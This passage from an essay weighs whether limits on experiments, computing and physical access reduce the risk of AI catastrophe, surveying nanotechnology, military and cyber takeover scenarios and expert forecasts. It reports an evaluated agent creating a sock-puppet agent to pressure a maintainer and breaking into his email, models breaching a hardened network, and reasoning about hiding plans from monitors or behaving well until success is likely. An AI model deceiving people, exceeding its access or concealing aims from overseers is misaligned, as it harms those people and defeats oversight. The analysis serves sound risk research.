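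The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore evidence against the broadest version of Kapoor and Narayanan's view. AI solved problems that mathematicians had considered important for decades, and Lean caught the errors. Most sciences have neither an agreed list of great problems nor an automatic way to check answers, so their concern may be more justified there. The disagreement between Amodei and Teslo will take longer to settle. At seven years per drug, most drugs that entered trials in 2026 will not finish them until about 2033.

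## What the limits mean for catastrophic risk

Slow experiments would delay some routes to catastrophe much more than others. A new kind of weapon might take years of laboratory work, but an attack on a company's network needs only computers. The table sorts the main scenarios by what would delay them.

| What the scenario waits for | Example | What could hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| New physical technology | Molecular machines that copy themselves | Experiments, and perhaps physics |
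| Existing factories, laboratories and weapons | An AI system takes over military drones or has robots built | Materials, equipment and the people who operate it |
| Computers and people | Cyberattack, persuasion, gradual takeover of institutions | Defenders who notice and respond |

### The nanotechnology scenario

The best-known scenario that depends on new technology comes from Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. An AI system gets onto the internet and orders proteins from commercial laboratories. It bribes or persuades someone who has no idea what they are for to mix them, and they form a microscopic factory. The factory builds tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. In premises, the argument is this:

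1. Physics allows self-copying machines powerful enough to do this.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system could design them with few experiments.
3. Laboratories and unwitting helpers would do the physical work.

Therefore a superintelligence could kill everyone before anyone knew there was a conflict.

Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, so he would expect a real superintelligence to find something better. In defence of premise 2, he says critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, an objection he hears less often since AlphaFold. But AlphaFold had a large archive of measured structures to learn from, and nobody has built a factory like the one he describes. A critique of the scenario, *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, drew on advice from Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, about experiments in mechanosynthesis, the building of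 structures by moving atoms into place. With so few results to learn from, a designer would probably need many rounds of testing.

Suppose the design took 20 rounds, and a laboratory needed two weeks to make and test each version. The work would take about nine months, however fast the AI system ran. If better simulations reduced the 20 rounds to three, the work would take six weeks.

If Anyone Builds It compares software with space probes. Programmers experiment constantly because mistakes are easy to fix, whereas probe builders work hard to get everything right before launch. A very fast thinker could take the same care over anything it built. But probe builders rely on well-understood physics and test their parts on the ground first.

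Cannell, who argued that the brain is close to the practical limit of energy efficiency, rejects premise 1 for a similar reason. He thinks cells already copy and arrange information with nearly the least energy possible, so no machine could be much more efficient, whatever its materials. But a self-copying machine would be dangerous if it spread faster than people could respond, as some ordinary viruses already do, even if it used no less energy than a bacterium.

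A defender of Cannell's view can reply that evolution has been improving things that copy themselves for billions of years, and that recent pandemics killed only a small share of humanity. This is some evidence that a vastly better design isn't easy to find. It is weaker evidence about deliberate harm, because evolution favours germs that spread, and a germ that killed all its hosts would die out with them.

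The time needed for experiments is the better objection, because it makes a sudden, secret attack much less likely. But *AGI Ruin* also lists routes to catastrophe that don't need nanotechnology, such as manipulating people or building a more intelligent system on hacked computers.

### Existing weapons and factories

An AI system could try to use the weapons and factories that people already have. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) considers three ways it might defeat an army: seize existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten commanders into standing down. As a company commander in the American military, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid.

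The American military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its equipment, which generally has no internet connection, and crews still have to launch its drones. The military also changes slowly. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

Steckler argues that the worst scenarios are improbable because a takeover would need many unlikely events to happen. If four independent steps each had a 30 per cent chance, all four would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. But the steps aren't independent, because a system capable enough to manage one of them would probably be good at the others. The three takeover methods he describes are also alternatives, so each one adds to the total risk.

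The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on whether armies keep people in control. Steckler is responding to Cotra and others, who think governments and militaries may come to depend completely on AI systems. His examples are good evidence that such dependence would normally take decades to develop, though a war or an arms race could speed it up.

AI systems' lack of bodies might not protect people for long either. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls this the best possible counterargument to a takeover, but replies that AI systems could control existing robots, including self-driving cars, or build more. He also doubts they would need robots, since people already do a great deal of work for others they have never met.

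### Attacks that need only computers and people

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It reports that both OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security controls, and AISI had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

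*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, without the long waits that slow biologists down.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models better starting access than AISI intended. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was there to respond to an intruder. This is probably the most important difference, because 15 hours might be long enough for a security team to notice and respond. The result is strong evidence that these models can get through a well-secured network without human help, but not that they could do so while someone was trying to stop them.

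An AI system can also try to deceive the people who get in its way. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example from Christiano's lecture in Toronto in November 2026. During an AISI evaluation, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. When the software's maintainer became an obstacle, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

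AI systems might gradually take over institutions without any attack. Companies and governments could hand over one decision after another because the systems made those decisions well, until nobody could take them back. This might take decades, but it would not require any new physical technology.

### Does a limited system have to be safe?

It is tempting to take the limits on computing and research as a reason not to worry:

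1. Physics, mathematics and slow experiments limit what any intelligence can do.
2. AI systems can't escape these limits.

Therefore no AI system could overpower humanity.

AI systems face real limits, but a limit protects people only if it is close to what people can already do. No missile can travel faster than light, but that doesn't protect a missile's target. In Go, no program can do better than perfect play, but human professionals turned out to be far below that limit. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

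An attacker also only needs to be better than its opponents, who face the same limits. The models that broke into AISI's network had to beat its defences, but they didn't have to find the best possible attack or use their chips efficiently.

Slow plans can succeed as well, provided that nobody notices them in time or is able to stop them. If people have the same chance of discovering a plan every month, then

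chance that it stays secret = (1 − monthly chance of discovery)^(number of months)

With a 2 per cent chance of discovery each month, a one-year plan stays secret 78 per cent of the time and a five-year plan 30 per cent. If closer monitoring raises the monthly chance to 10 per cent, those figures fall to 28 per cent and 0.2 per cent. Slowness is therefore a good protection only when people are watching closely. A system that got better at hiding over time would also lower the monthly chance of discovery.

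Discovering an AI system's plan doesn't help if people can't agree on how to respond. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's argument that an AI system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI system, the government or a technology company.

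### What delays are worth

Limits still matter even though a limited system can be dangerous, because every physical step gives someone a chance to intervene. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a laboratory could refuse a suspicious order, and in Steckler's, a drone crew could refuse to launch.

Failed attempts would also attract attention. *AGI Ruin* considers using an AGI to destroy all the world's AI chips, so that nobody could build a more dangerous one, and says people would notice long before the thousandth failed try. People should also notice if an AI system repeatedly tried and failed to seize power. But a system that understood this would have a reason to behave well until it was confident of success, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety.

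AI systems' dependence on people protects against catastrophe only while it lasts. Companies will keep automating the jobs that these systems need people to do, because automation saves money.

Delays can also hurt the defenders more than the attacker. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes a scenario in which a century of technological progress happens in ten years. At that pace, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier choice. New weapons could arrive ten times as fast while people still thought, and legislatures still acted, at their usual speed. Many of the severe bottlenecks in such a world would limit its ability to respond.

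### Where the main disagreements lie

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to far surpass human ability before any limit stops it. Both helped write *The Problem*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome is human extinction. If they are right about the goals, slow experiments might change how and when a catastrophe happened without preventing it.

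Amodei takes the limits on research more seriously, as his tenfold forecast for biology shows. Yet he writes that 50 million AI geniuses, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky because he doubts that they would choose to, though he considers dangerous behaviour a real risk. He thinks models learn a wide range of humanlike characters from their training data instead of pursuing one goal relentlessly.

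Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on bottlenecks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform society because organisations adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish intelligence from power, and expect people to test AI systems in minor roles before trusting them with important ones. They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They therefore recommend making society more resilient to accidents and attacks, and oppose drastic measures to prevent superintelligence.

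Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best for hospitals, armies and other institutions that can refuse to adopt a system. A criminal, or an AI system acting without permission, doesn't have to wait for anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, for example to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. This is a good answer for organisations that act quickly. But if most organisations adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, many will also be slow to adopt the defences.

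Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, is much more worried about the near future. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him saying in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, he means that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. He puts the chance at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible.

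In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow. His main reason for concern about the very short term, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is that AI is increasingly automating its own development. He also argues that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that companies may fail to notice when something goes wrong. He fears that if a company did pause, someone might steal its models or methods.

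These probabilities are one expert's judgement, not the output of a model or experiment. They depend most on AI speeding up AI research, which METR thinks has begun at Anthropic. Slow laboratory work would do little to prevent that, but a shortage of chips for AI experiments might. Evidence that such a shortage was holding back AI research would therefore be a much better reason to doubt Christiano's timetable than the length of clinical trials.

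Some people who expect slower progress still think the world may be in danger. Ege Erdil, who helped estimate how much more efficient conventional chips can get, thinks full automation is as likely to come after 2040 as before. Yet Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2027, puts the chance above 50 per cent. They agreed that the difference matters little for what to do now, because either figure is high enough that the world needs a plan.
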